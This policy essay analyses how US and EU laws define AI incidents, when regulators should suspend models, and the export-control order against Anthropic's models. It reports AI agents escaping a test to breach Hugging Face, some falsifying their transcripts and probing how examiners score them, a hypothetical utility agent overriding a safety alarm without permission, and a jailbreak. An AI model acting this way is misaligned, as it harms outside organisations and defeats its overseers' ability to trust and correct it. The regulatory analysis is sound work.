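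The better answer to OpenAI is that "outside" can refer to where the conduct happened. The test was still running, but the break-in took place on the machines of a company that had not agreed to take part. This reading also fits the purpose of the exception, which is to protect experiments, not their effects on third parties. A court could still prefer the other reading, and an official with only hours to decide should not have to guess which one it would adopt.

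The drafters probably did not have this case in mind, because the sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the break-in and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Anadolu describes the disclosure as the bill's immediate catalyst. That may explain when the sponsors introduced the bill, but it cannot explain the wording of that draft.

The exception might also lead the Act to exclude the attack on Hugging Face but cover the less serious RubyGems flood of unwanted packages. The flood apparently came from a training run, and training is not obviously testing.

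SB 53's deception category has a narrower exception, which covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but LawAI reports that some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, behavior the test was not designed to elicit. Congress could copy SB 53's wording, or end its own exception as soon as a system acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

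### Would European regulators have to be told?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier models. According to LawAI, this does not show that EU law required the report. LawAI also says that OpenAI sent the AI Office no report about RubyGems and has not disclosed whether it sent one about the Australian health portal.

LawAI traces the uncertainty to how the EU wrote the Act. Its definition of a serious incident was meant for AI systems, which are products set up for particular uses. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers added rules for the underlying models and relied on the old definition without adapting it. The Hugging Face attack could plausibly count only as serious harm to property, and "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects. The agents stole data and credentials but damaged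 nothing physical, so on this reading there was no duty to report the attack. SB 53 avoids this problem by defining property to include intangible property.

The Commission has tried to close the gap through guidelines, which add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has a similar reporting category for cases where a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach. The guidelines' examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from this that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. That inference is reasonable, though neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

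Another difficulty is that the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market, and the internal model behind most of the attack was not meant for release. LawAI's solution relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the agents had escaped but before they broke into Hugging Face. If Sol's involvement created a duty to report, the report would have to cover the internal model too, because omitting it would leave out most of the relevant information.

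The argument is persuasive for July, but only because a public model happened to be involved. The same attack by internal models alone might create no duty to report. LawAI therefore proposes that developers also report incidents involving only internal models if these have a substantial effect in the EU. It would extend the duty to loss of control itself, and to near misses that indicate a material increase in risk. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation regulators do. That could help when a company is unsure whether to report, but not when it has failed to notice the incident.

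### Four cases

Four cases show how the definitions differ. We assume that every model is large enough for the laws to apply and that the RAISE Act is already in force.

The Hugging Face breach is the July attack. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government portal in June, and we assume that they read some pages without permission and changed nothing. The Fable 5 case is a jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get past the Anthropic model's safeguards. We assume that the model explained how to break into a network and that nobody acted on the answer. This is misuse, and it is closer to the fear behind the June order than to loss of control.

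In the last case, which is hypothetical, a power utility uses an agent to schedule maintenance. To keep a job from being interrupted, the agent raises the temperature at which a transformer's alarm goes off, although it has no permission to change safety settings. An engineer notices the next morning and resets the alarm, and nothing has broken.

| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Medicare access | Fable 5 jailbreak | Power utility |
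|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act: "covered incident" | Yes, unless the testing exception applies | Possibly, depending on the agents' task and whether it was a test | Possibly, on a literal reading of "goal" | Probably |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill: "adverse AI incident" | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: "critical safety incident" | Only if the falsified transcripts showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | No | No | No |
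| EU AI Act: "serious incident", wording alone | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |
| EU AI Act, read with the guidelines and Code | Probably | Possibly, if the breach was serious enough | No | No |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers all four cases, so an official cannot use it to decide which of them deserves a ban. The state laws clearly cover none of the four, even though two of the cases involve agents entering other organisations' systems.

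The power utility case is the most worrying omission, because the agent had access to equipment that people's lives may depend on. The EU definition requires a serious and irreversible disruption, so it would apply only after the power had failed. The state laws would not cover the case even if the agent had hidden the change from the utility's engineers, because their deception category covers only deception of the model's developer.

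California has started to reconsider its definition. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The deadline was 16 November. Two days later, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

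LawAI proposes that the state make several observable events reportable whether or not they cause harm. These include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI prefers such events because a developer can recognise them without first judging whether catastrophic risk has increased. The list would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach and might cover the Medicare access. It might miss the power utility incident, since the agent bypassed the customer's controls rather than the developer's and disrupted nothing. LawAI would also require reports of near misses, which should cover that incident if the developer hears of it.

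### Acting too late or too often

Lowering a harm threshold only partly solves the problem of acting late, because losses take weeks to add up and an agent can copy stolen credentials in seconds. The Hugging Face attack might have met a $10 million threshold, but officials would have had to wait for the clean-up bills to find out.

Conduct triggers are faster, but they could be met very often. If each case behind OpenAI's 100 or more notices had been grounds for a ban, officials would have spent the summer sorting trivial cases from serious ones. Companies might also have monitored their agents less closely to have less to report.

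Weaker triggers should justify only milder measures. Unauthorised conduct alone could justify suspending the agents involved and preserving their logs. A ban on a model in public use should require something more, such as serious harm, an attack on outsiders' systems, resistance to a shutdown order, or access to the model's own weights. A size threshold would determine which companies these rules cover, and a test result could justify conditions on release.

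A restriction on computing power needs different evidence from a ban. Throttling a system makes sense when it is still running and using that power. Halting a developer's training makes sense only if the fault seems likely to recur in its next models, for instance because several of its models have already misbehaved in the same way. The Kill Switch Act mentions reducing the computing power allocated to a system, but none of the five definitions identifies an event that should stop a training run.

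Even graduated triggers will sometimes stop a harmless system. In the power utility case, a conduct trigger might leave the company without its scheduling agent for a few days, whereas a harm trigger would let the agent run until a transformer failed.

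## How much proof should a ban need, and when should it be lifted?

After an incident, officials can often establish what a system did, but they can rarely be sure what it would do next. If they wait for certainty they will act late, and if they act on every suspicion they will cut off many customers for nothing. A simple cost-benefit rule makes the trade-off explicit. An authority should stop the system if

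p × r × H > C

where p is the probability that serious harm would follow without a stop, r is the share of that harm that stopping averts, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the stop to the developer and everyone who relies on the system.

### Short stops and long stops

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI agent has broken into another company's servers, and officials fear an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. Stopping the agent's model would cost $50 million a day and prevent half the damage, or $5 billion. A 20-day stop would cost $1 billion, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost if p, the probability of an attack without the stop, is above 0.2. A three-day stop that prevented the same damage would cost $150 million, lowering the threshold to 0.03.

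This comparison makes the short stop look better than it is, because it holds r, the share of harm averted, fixed. Three days may be enough to revoke stolen passwords, but if the fault is still there when the model returns to service, the attack could happen on day ten. If a three-day stop averts only a tenth of the harm, its threshold rises to 0.15.

| Length of stop | Cost | Break-even p if the stop averts half the harm | Break-even p if it averts a tenth |
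|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $150 million | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 20 days | $1 billion | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 days | $5 billion | 1 | None |

A short suspension also gives investigators time to examine the agent's logs. Suppose officials start with p at 0.05, which justifies a suspension of three days but not 20. If the logs show that the agent holds passwords for a chain of hospitals, p might rise to 0.3. Another 17 days would cost $850 million and avert $1.5 billion in losses, so officials should extend the suspension. If the logs show that the agent copied nothing and no longer has access, p might fall to 0.01, and they should lift it. Officials can therefore start a short suspension on weak evidence and require strong evidence to extend it.

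These thresholds are lower than the usual legal standards of proof. In most US civil cases a claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Either standard would block the 17-day extension at p = 0.3, although the extension is clearly worthwhile. But courts apply those standards mainly to past events, and p is a forecast. A law could require firm evidence that the agent broke in, which logs can often provide, and accept a modest probability that it would do something worse.

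The rule works badly when harm is irreversible. Any figure for the harm of human extinction is arbitrary, and a high enough figure would justify banning every model on a one-in-a-billion chance. The rule also doesn't account for officials being able to undo most bans but not bring back the dead or recall stolen weights. Officials should have to name something the system has done or can do, and explain how it could lead to the harm, so that irreversibility can't be used to justify banning everything.

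Often nobody knows p, because new kinds of AI agent have no track record. One expert might say 0.01 and another 0.3, and the rule would justify a 20-day stop only at the higher estimate. Officials can still ask whether they are confident that p is below 0.03. If they aren't, a three-day stop is reasonable, and they should use it to narrow the range of estimates.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

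A precise estimate of p can also mislead. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, had such an estimate months before it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, a flight-control program, to push the plane's nose down. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying.

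In December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in 30 years, according to a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Aerospace America reports that the agency's head later defended the decision not to ground the fleet, saying the FAA had believed the directive to pilots was enough.

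A rough calculation suggests why waiting could have looked acceptable. The estimate implies about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, so the implied chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%. That figure was low partly because the engineers assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. In Boeing's tests, a company pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, a delay he described as catastrophic.

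Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. One crash can't prove that the 2% figure was wrong, but the assumption about pilots was too weak a basis for such a big decision.

Authorities in China, Britain, France and other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA's acting head still said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding". The next morning Boeing showed the agency that the two crashed aircraft had followed similar flight paths, and reported that a part from the wreckage was in the position that allows MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

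The acting administrator issued the order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), under a law that allows orders to take immediate effect when an air safety emergency requires it (49 U.S.C. 46105(c)). He found only similarities between the crashes that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause", and did not claim to know why the aircraft had crashed. In terms of the rule, H was hundreds of lives and p was uncertain but no longer small.

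It is unclear how much proof the FAA requires before it grounds an aircraft. In 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 after battery fires that killed nobody, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). HSToday reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, and that the agency agreed.

The grounding lasted 20 months. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows what the agency did before lifting it:

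- Investigators identified seven safety issues, and Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight computers at once.
- The FAA tested the software for failures, audited how Boeing had written it, and tested the workload of crews from four airlines.
- FAA and Boeing pilots flew a certification test, and the FAA's administrator later flew the aircraft himself.
- A board of experts who had played no part in the original certification reviewed Boeing's changes, and the FAA addressed all its recommendations on the return to service.
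- Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped to test the new pilot training, and the public commented on both the training and the design changes.

The FAA withdrew the order on 18 November 2020. The FAA's rescission, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), states that the two accidents had a common cause and allows flights only after operators have made the required corrections and trained their pilots. The FAA also inspected newly built aircraft individually. FLYING (2020) reports that victims' families still criticized the review and the agency's alleged closeness to Boeing.

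A grounding need not last this long. After an incident with a Boeing 737-9 MAX on 5 January 2024, 171 aircraft of that type were grounded, but by 24 January the FAA had approved an inspection and maintenance process for returning them to service (FAA, 2024). Inspectors could clear those aircraft individually, whereas ending the earlier grounding required a new design.

AI models resemble the earlier case, since every copy has the same weights and usually the same faults. But they become outdated much faster than aircraft, so a 20-month suspension would effectively end a model's commercial life. With the invented numbers above, even certain harm would not justify a stop of more than 100 days. The daily cost would probably fall as customers switched to other models, but the developer would still have little reason to repair the old one.

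### The reactor that stayed on

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US reactors, faced a similar decision in 2001 and let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running. Inspectors at other plants had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In August, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its scheduled refuelling at the end of March.

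The evidence against Davis-Besse was indirect but substantial. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order in November. FirstEnergy then offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if necessary, and bring the shutdown forward to 16 February. The NRC accepted and dropped the order.

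On 7 March 2002, during that shutdown, FirstEnergy found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through six inches of steel in the lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's water, and it had begun to bulge.

The GAO calls the NRC's reasoning a "Catch-22" because the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but could get that proof only through a shutdown. The NRC had no guidance on how much evidence a shutdown order required. The GAO's consultants considered the NRC's risk estimate too low, but even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted.

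The NRC disputed this kind of criticism. Its inspector general had already accused it of requiring "absolute proof", and Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, replied that a shutdown order doesn't require that. Staff had considered the likely cracks and judged the risk of a few more weeks acceptably small. The inspection found cracks of the predicted size, but nobody had known about the hole. Meserve also wrote that the relevant experts all agreed that they had no significant safety concern. But Long was one of three staff members who had voted for the order, and in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* he complained that various parties had misdescribed his disagreement.

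Meserve is right that hindsight makes the decision look worse than it was. But his defence covers only the danger the staff already knew about, and an inspection is also valuable because it can find others. FirstEnergy was going to shut down for inspection anyway, so an order would have moved the shutdown forward by about seven weeks.

An AI regulator could easily face the same problem. The developer holds the logs and the list of running models, and OpenAI got its own list wrong in July. If officials need proof that only the developer can supply, a developer that keeps poor records will be the hardest to stop. A better standard would put part of the burden of proof on the developer. Once officials have shown that a serious breach occurred, the developer should have to provide reasonable assurance that the breach won't continue. If it can't, a short suspension should follow.

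### What should the order contain?

Written reasons are the easiest safeguard to provide. The FAA's grounding order fits on two pages and sets out the crashes, the new evidence, the legal basis and the right to challenge the order in court within 60 days. The NRC took a year to explain its Davis-Besse decision, and the explanation was incomplete, so the GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. An AI order should state the conduct or capability at issue, the versions of the model it covers, and the officials' estimate of the risk, even if it is a wide range.

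The order should also have an expiry date. The FAA's had none and was to last until the administrator decided that the emergency no longer required it. An open-ended order is easier to defend for an aircraft with a known fatal fault than for a model that officials suspended on thin evidence. An AI order might last three days on the authority's own finding, with a renewal of up to 20 days if officials publish new evidence. A developer could withhold records until the order expires, so time should not count while the authority waits for logs it has requested.

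Proportionality means choosing the mildest measure that would still avert most of the harm. It applies to an order's exceptions as well as its scope. The FAA allowed aircraft already in flight to land, and permitted flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing. An AI order needs a similar exception so that the developer can run the model in isolation to find the fault and show that a repair works. The exception should specify how the model must be isolated, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

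Officials should also check whether the capability is already available elsewhere. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado would require this check before the government restricts an American model whose weights are private. If attackers can get the same help from an open-weight or foreign model, a ban mostly inconveniences honest users. If four in five attackers in the example above would switch to another model, r falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and a 20-day stop could at best break even.

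This check makes sense for misuse, the fear behind the June order against Anthropic, but it is much less relevant to a loss of control. An agent that has broken into a company's servers does the same damage whether or not a rival's model could have broken in too. After a loss of control, officials should check whether other models from the same developer have the same fault or can use what the first one left behind, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July.

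### Is there time to give notice?

Maldonado argues for milder steps before any shutdown. When the government learns of a jailbreak, it would tell the developer about the flaw in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. The developer would fix its safeguards and verify the fix, and officials would escalate only if that failed. Even then, they could first restrict the dangerous function or limit access to approved users. Companies would receive written notice, a chance to respond and a way to appeal.

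Maldonado's best evidence is that the June dispute ended with Anthropic's Mythos 5 becoming available again to about 100 vetted US institutions. If the government could accept restricted access at the end, perhaps it could have asked for it at the start. She also warns that companies will share less about their weaknesses if being candid leads to a shutdown. This harm is easy to leave out of C because it appears only in later incidents.

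Some harm may happen too fast for regulators to give notice before a ban. Attackers may exploit a jailbreak while engineers work on it, but the flaw stays in the same system. A runaway agent, however, can copy passwords to another server before the developer has responded to the notice. An agent with access to its developer's email might also learn of the planned shutdown.

Maldonado allows for this with an exception for "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but she doesn't say what makes a risk credible. Officials who want to act quickly will be tempted to use the exception every time. The exception could also be too narrow, since the July attack needed a fast response but wasn't close to a catastrophe.

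Under aviation law, the FAA can act in an emergency before hearing from the company or the public, but it must then immediately begin a proceeding in which they can respond. An AI law could likewise allow a three-day suspension without notice, and require written reasons within a day and a hearing before any renewal. The developer would be unable to prevent a mistaken suspension, but it would last no more than three days unless renewed after a hearing.

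Milder remedies can also fail. The FAA issued a directive to pilots after the first crash, but the second crash followed about four months later. OpenAI's quick repair in early July failed too. If officials choose a milder step, they should decide in advance what evidence would show that it isn't working and which measure they would take next.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

The conditions for lifting a ban should be public from the start, or as soon as investigators know enough to write them. The FAA's original order gave only a general test, and the agency did not publish the proposed corrections for comment until August 2020, almost 17 months later. Maldonado reports that private letters settled the order against Anthropic's models and produced no published standard, so other developers could not learn from it how to avoid or end such an order.

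The conditions for lifting a ban after a loss-of-control incident could follow the steps of the 737 MAX review. The developer would explain the cause, account for every version and copy of the model, revoke any access the agents had gained, and show that the repair works. Outside testers would then try to reproduce the failure and look for other ways it could happen. OpenAI did much of this before its October restart, but it judged the results itself.

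Checks on a repair can be more or less independent of the company that made it. The FAA normally delegates some compliance findings to Boeing, but HSToday reports that the agency made those findings itself for the 737 MAX redesign. AI regulators may lack the staff to do their own checks and might have to rely on outside groups such as METR. Those groups would need the right to verify repairs.

Tests are also less conclusive for AI models than for aircraft. Many of the July agents tried to find out how an examiner would score them, which flight software doesn't do. A model that passes may have learned to recognise the test. Officials could respond by restoring access in stages, first in isolation, then for a small group of monitored users, and finally for everyone. At each stage they would collect evidence from real use, and they could withdraw access again with less disruption than after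 a full release.

Some conditions should continue after a suspended model returns to use. When the NRC let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant restart in March 2004, it required yearly independent assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years, because it had found that the owner put production ahead of safety. Few AI models stay in use that long, so if an incident comes from a developer's habits, such as restarting tests before it understands an escape, the conditions should apply to the company and its next models as well as to the suspended one.

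## Can export control law take an AI model offline?

Export control law has taken AI models offline once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and within hours the company switched off both models for everyone. The order was reportedly a response to a jailbreak of Fable 5, and so to feared misuse rather than a loss of control. The government lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on its legality.

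### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. People quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* said agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days before the release.

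Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any transfer of its top AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and the company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

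The letter did not demand a worldwide shutdown, and a company able to check its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to do this in real time. Its other models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models that were shut down while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

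Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. Anthropic could then give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

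### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the order.

The government considered the flaw serious. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to either fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks and said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing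 body (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

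In terms of the rule p × r × H > C, Anthropic was arguing that r, the share of harm a stop would avert, was close to zero because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The company ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could repeat the test. Nobody outside government can check the government's assessment in this way, because they have not seen it. Anthropic's account of the jailbreak itself is better supported.

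Officials may have had another concern besides the jailbreak. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that they also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If this was the real concern, showing that weaker models could reproduce the Amazon result would not address it.

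Hoefer thinks the government has yet to decide whether to control only abilities that adversaries cannot get elsewhere, or any dangerous ability. The second policy is easier to run, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. It would also cover nearly every frontier model.

### The legal theory

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Department of Commerce control civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. To restrict a model under these regulations, BIS needs to show that the model is a covered item, that there is a recognised risk, and that giving someone access to the model counts as an export.

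Lutnick's letter relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this was new because an earlier rule, from January 2025, had covered model weights but not models as such, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required.

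Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies a possible exemption in 15 C.F.R. § 734.7 for software that is already in wide circulation. The exemption could make Commerce's order on Fable 5 harder to defend. If giving people access to a model releases its technology, Anthropic arguably released that technology to the whole public on 9 June, and the exemption could apply. If access doesn't release the technology, the exemption may not apply, but the order also loses much of its basis.

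The recognised risk came from 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person. Commerce could argue that a user in Canada might pass the model's help on to China, although the same argument would justify worldwide controls on almost any technology.

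Section 4817 depends on the technology rather than on a list of countries, which may be why Commerce cited it as well. Its procedure includes consultation between agencies and public notice. Commerce skipped the public notice by using an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a named company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. In June, Commerce used one against nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

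The deemed-export rule allows an export order to apply to people inside the country. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, giving controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada.

### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

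Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to fix a sorting function and gets back 20 lines of code. The model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that in such cases access to a capability crosses the border, rather than possession of a technology.

Rozenshtein considers whether the government might be controlling the weights, dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only people with access to them, such as Anthropic's foreign engineers, while a programmer in Toronto could keep using the model.

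The definition of technology gives some support to a control on outputs. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation could be information necessary to develop that tool, and sending it abroad could be an export. The 20 lines that sort court dates would not qualify. To justify blocking them too, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate harmless answers from dangerous ones, and that argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

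On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay, which examines the published text, is more sceptical. It rejects the outputs theory as a defence of this order because the letter names the two models, not their answers, and because answers that nobody has yet requested are at most "potential access" to technology. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release.

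The essay's main objection is that BIS has traditionally treated a release as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code, and has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable 5 users see the model's answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that companies have long relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that took the same view of remote access to software. The opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June.

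Commerce's best reply is probably that users can distill a model by sending it an enormous number of questions and training a competing model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can rebuild much of a model from its answers, giving them access looks more like transferring technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the original source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that laborious extraction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should. The analogy is not exact, because the regulations explicitly exclude object code but not AI models. Still, distillation is a reason to restrict customers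 who send millions of suspicious questions, but a weak reason to cut off customers who make ordinary requests, such as sorting a list.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending at the end of June. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought it necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied when foreigners used American software over the internet. Mayer Brown reasonably infers from the bill that BIS does not yet have this power, but the inference isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency may already have. The bill would cover remote access only to items that the regulations already control, so Commerce would still have to show that a model is one of them.

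### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have applied to them even if Anthropic had been able to separate the users it covered from the rest. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

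Legion claimed in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and a separate emergency-powers statute. It also relied on its contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop officials from treating an Anthropic competitor such as OpenAI the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

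Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court has therefore answered the question, and a challenge to a future order that lasts only a few weeks could end the same way.

### What Congress asked

Four members of the US House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June and asked for a reply by 26 June. They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what the criteria were for lifting the order and whether Commerce had followed the procedure in section 4817.

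Kessler gave a partial answer at the House hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be correct, but the members had asked about a different procedure, the one for identifying an emerging technology.

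Five Democrats in the US Senate (2026) wrote to the administration on 3 August, after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. They criticised the June order as opaque and unpredictable, but also said the July attack showed that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". They asked the administration to provide, within 30 days, its legal authorities, its criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, and a way for companies to appeal.

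The senators also asked what authority officials have to informally request changes to a model while an export penalty remains possible. On the day of their letter, the administration announced that it had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release. It did not disclose the framework's contents, according to Fortune (2026).

### What Anthropic changed

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

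CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The wording suggests that this verdict covers the earlier safeguards too. If so, it is hard to reconcile with the order, because the body Kessler named as the government's assessor would have thought highly of the safeguards whose failure prompted the shutdown.

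Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Spencer Fane reports that Lutnick, in his final letter, reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so.

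The company and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak enables beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale could have given both sides a better basis for their argument in June. But all four criteria concern deliberate misuse by people, so none measures how dangerous an agent is when it acts on its own.

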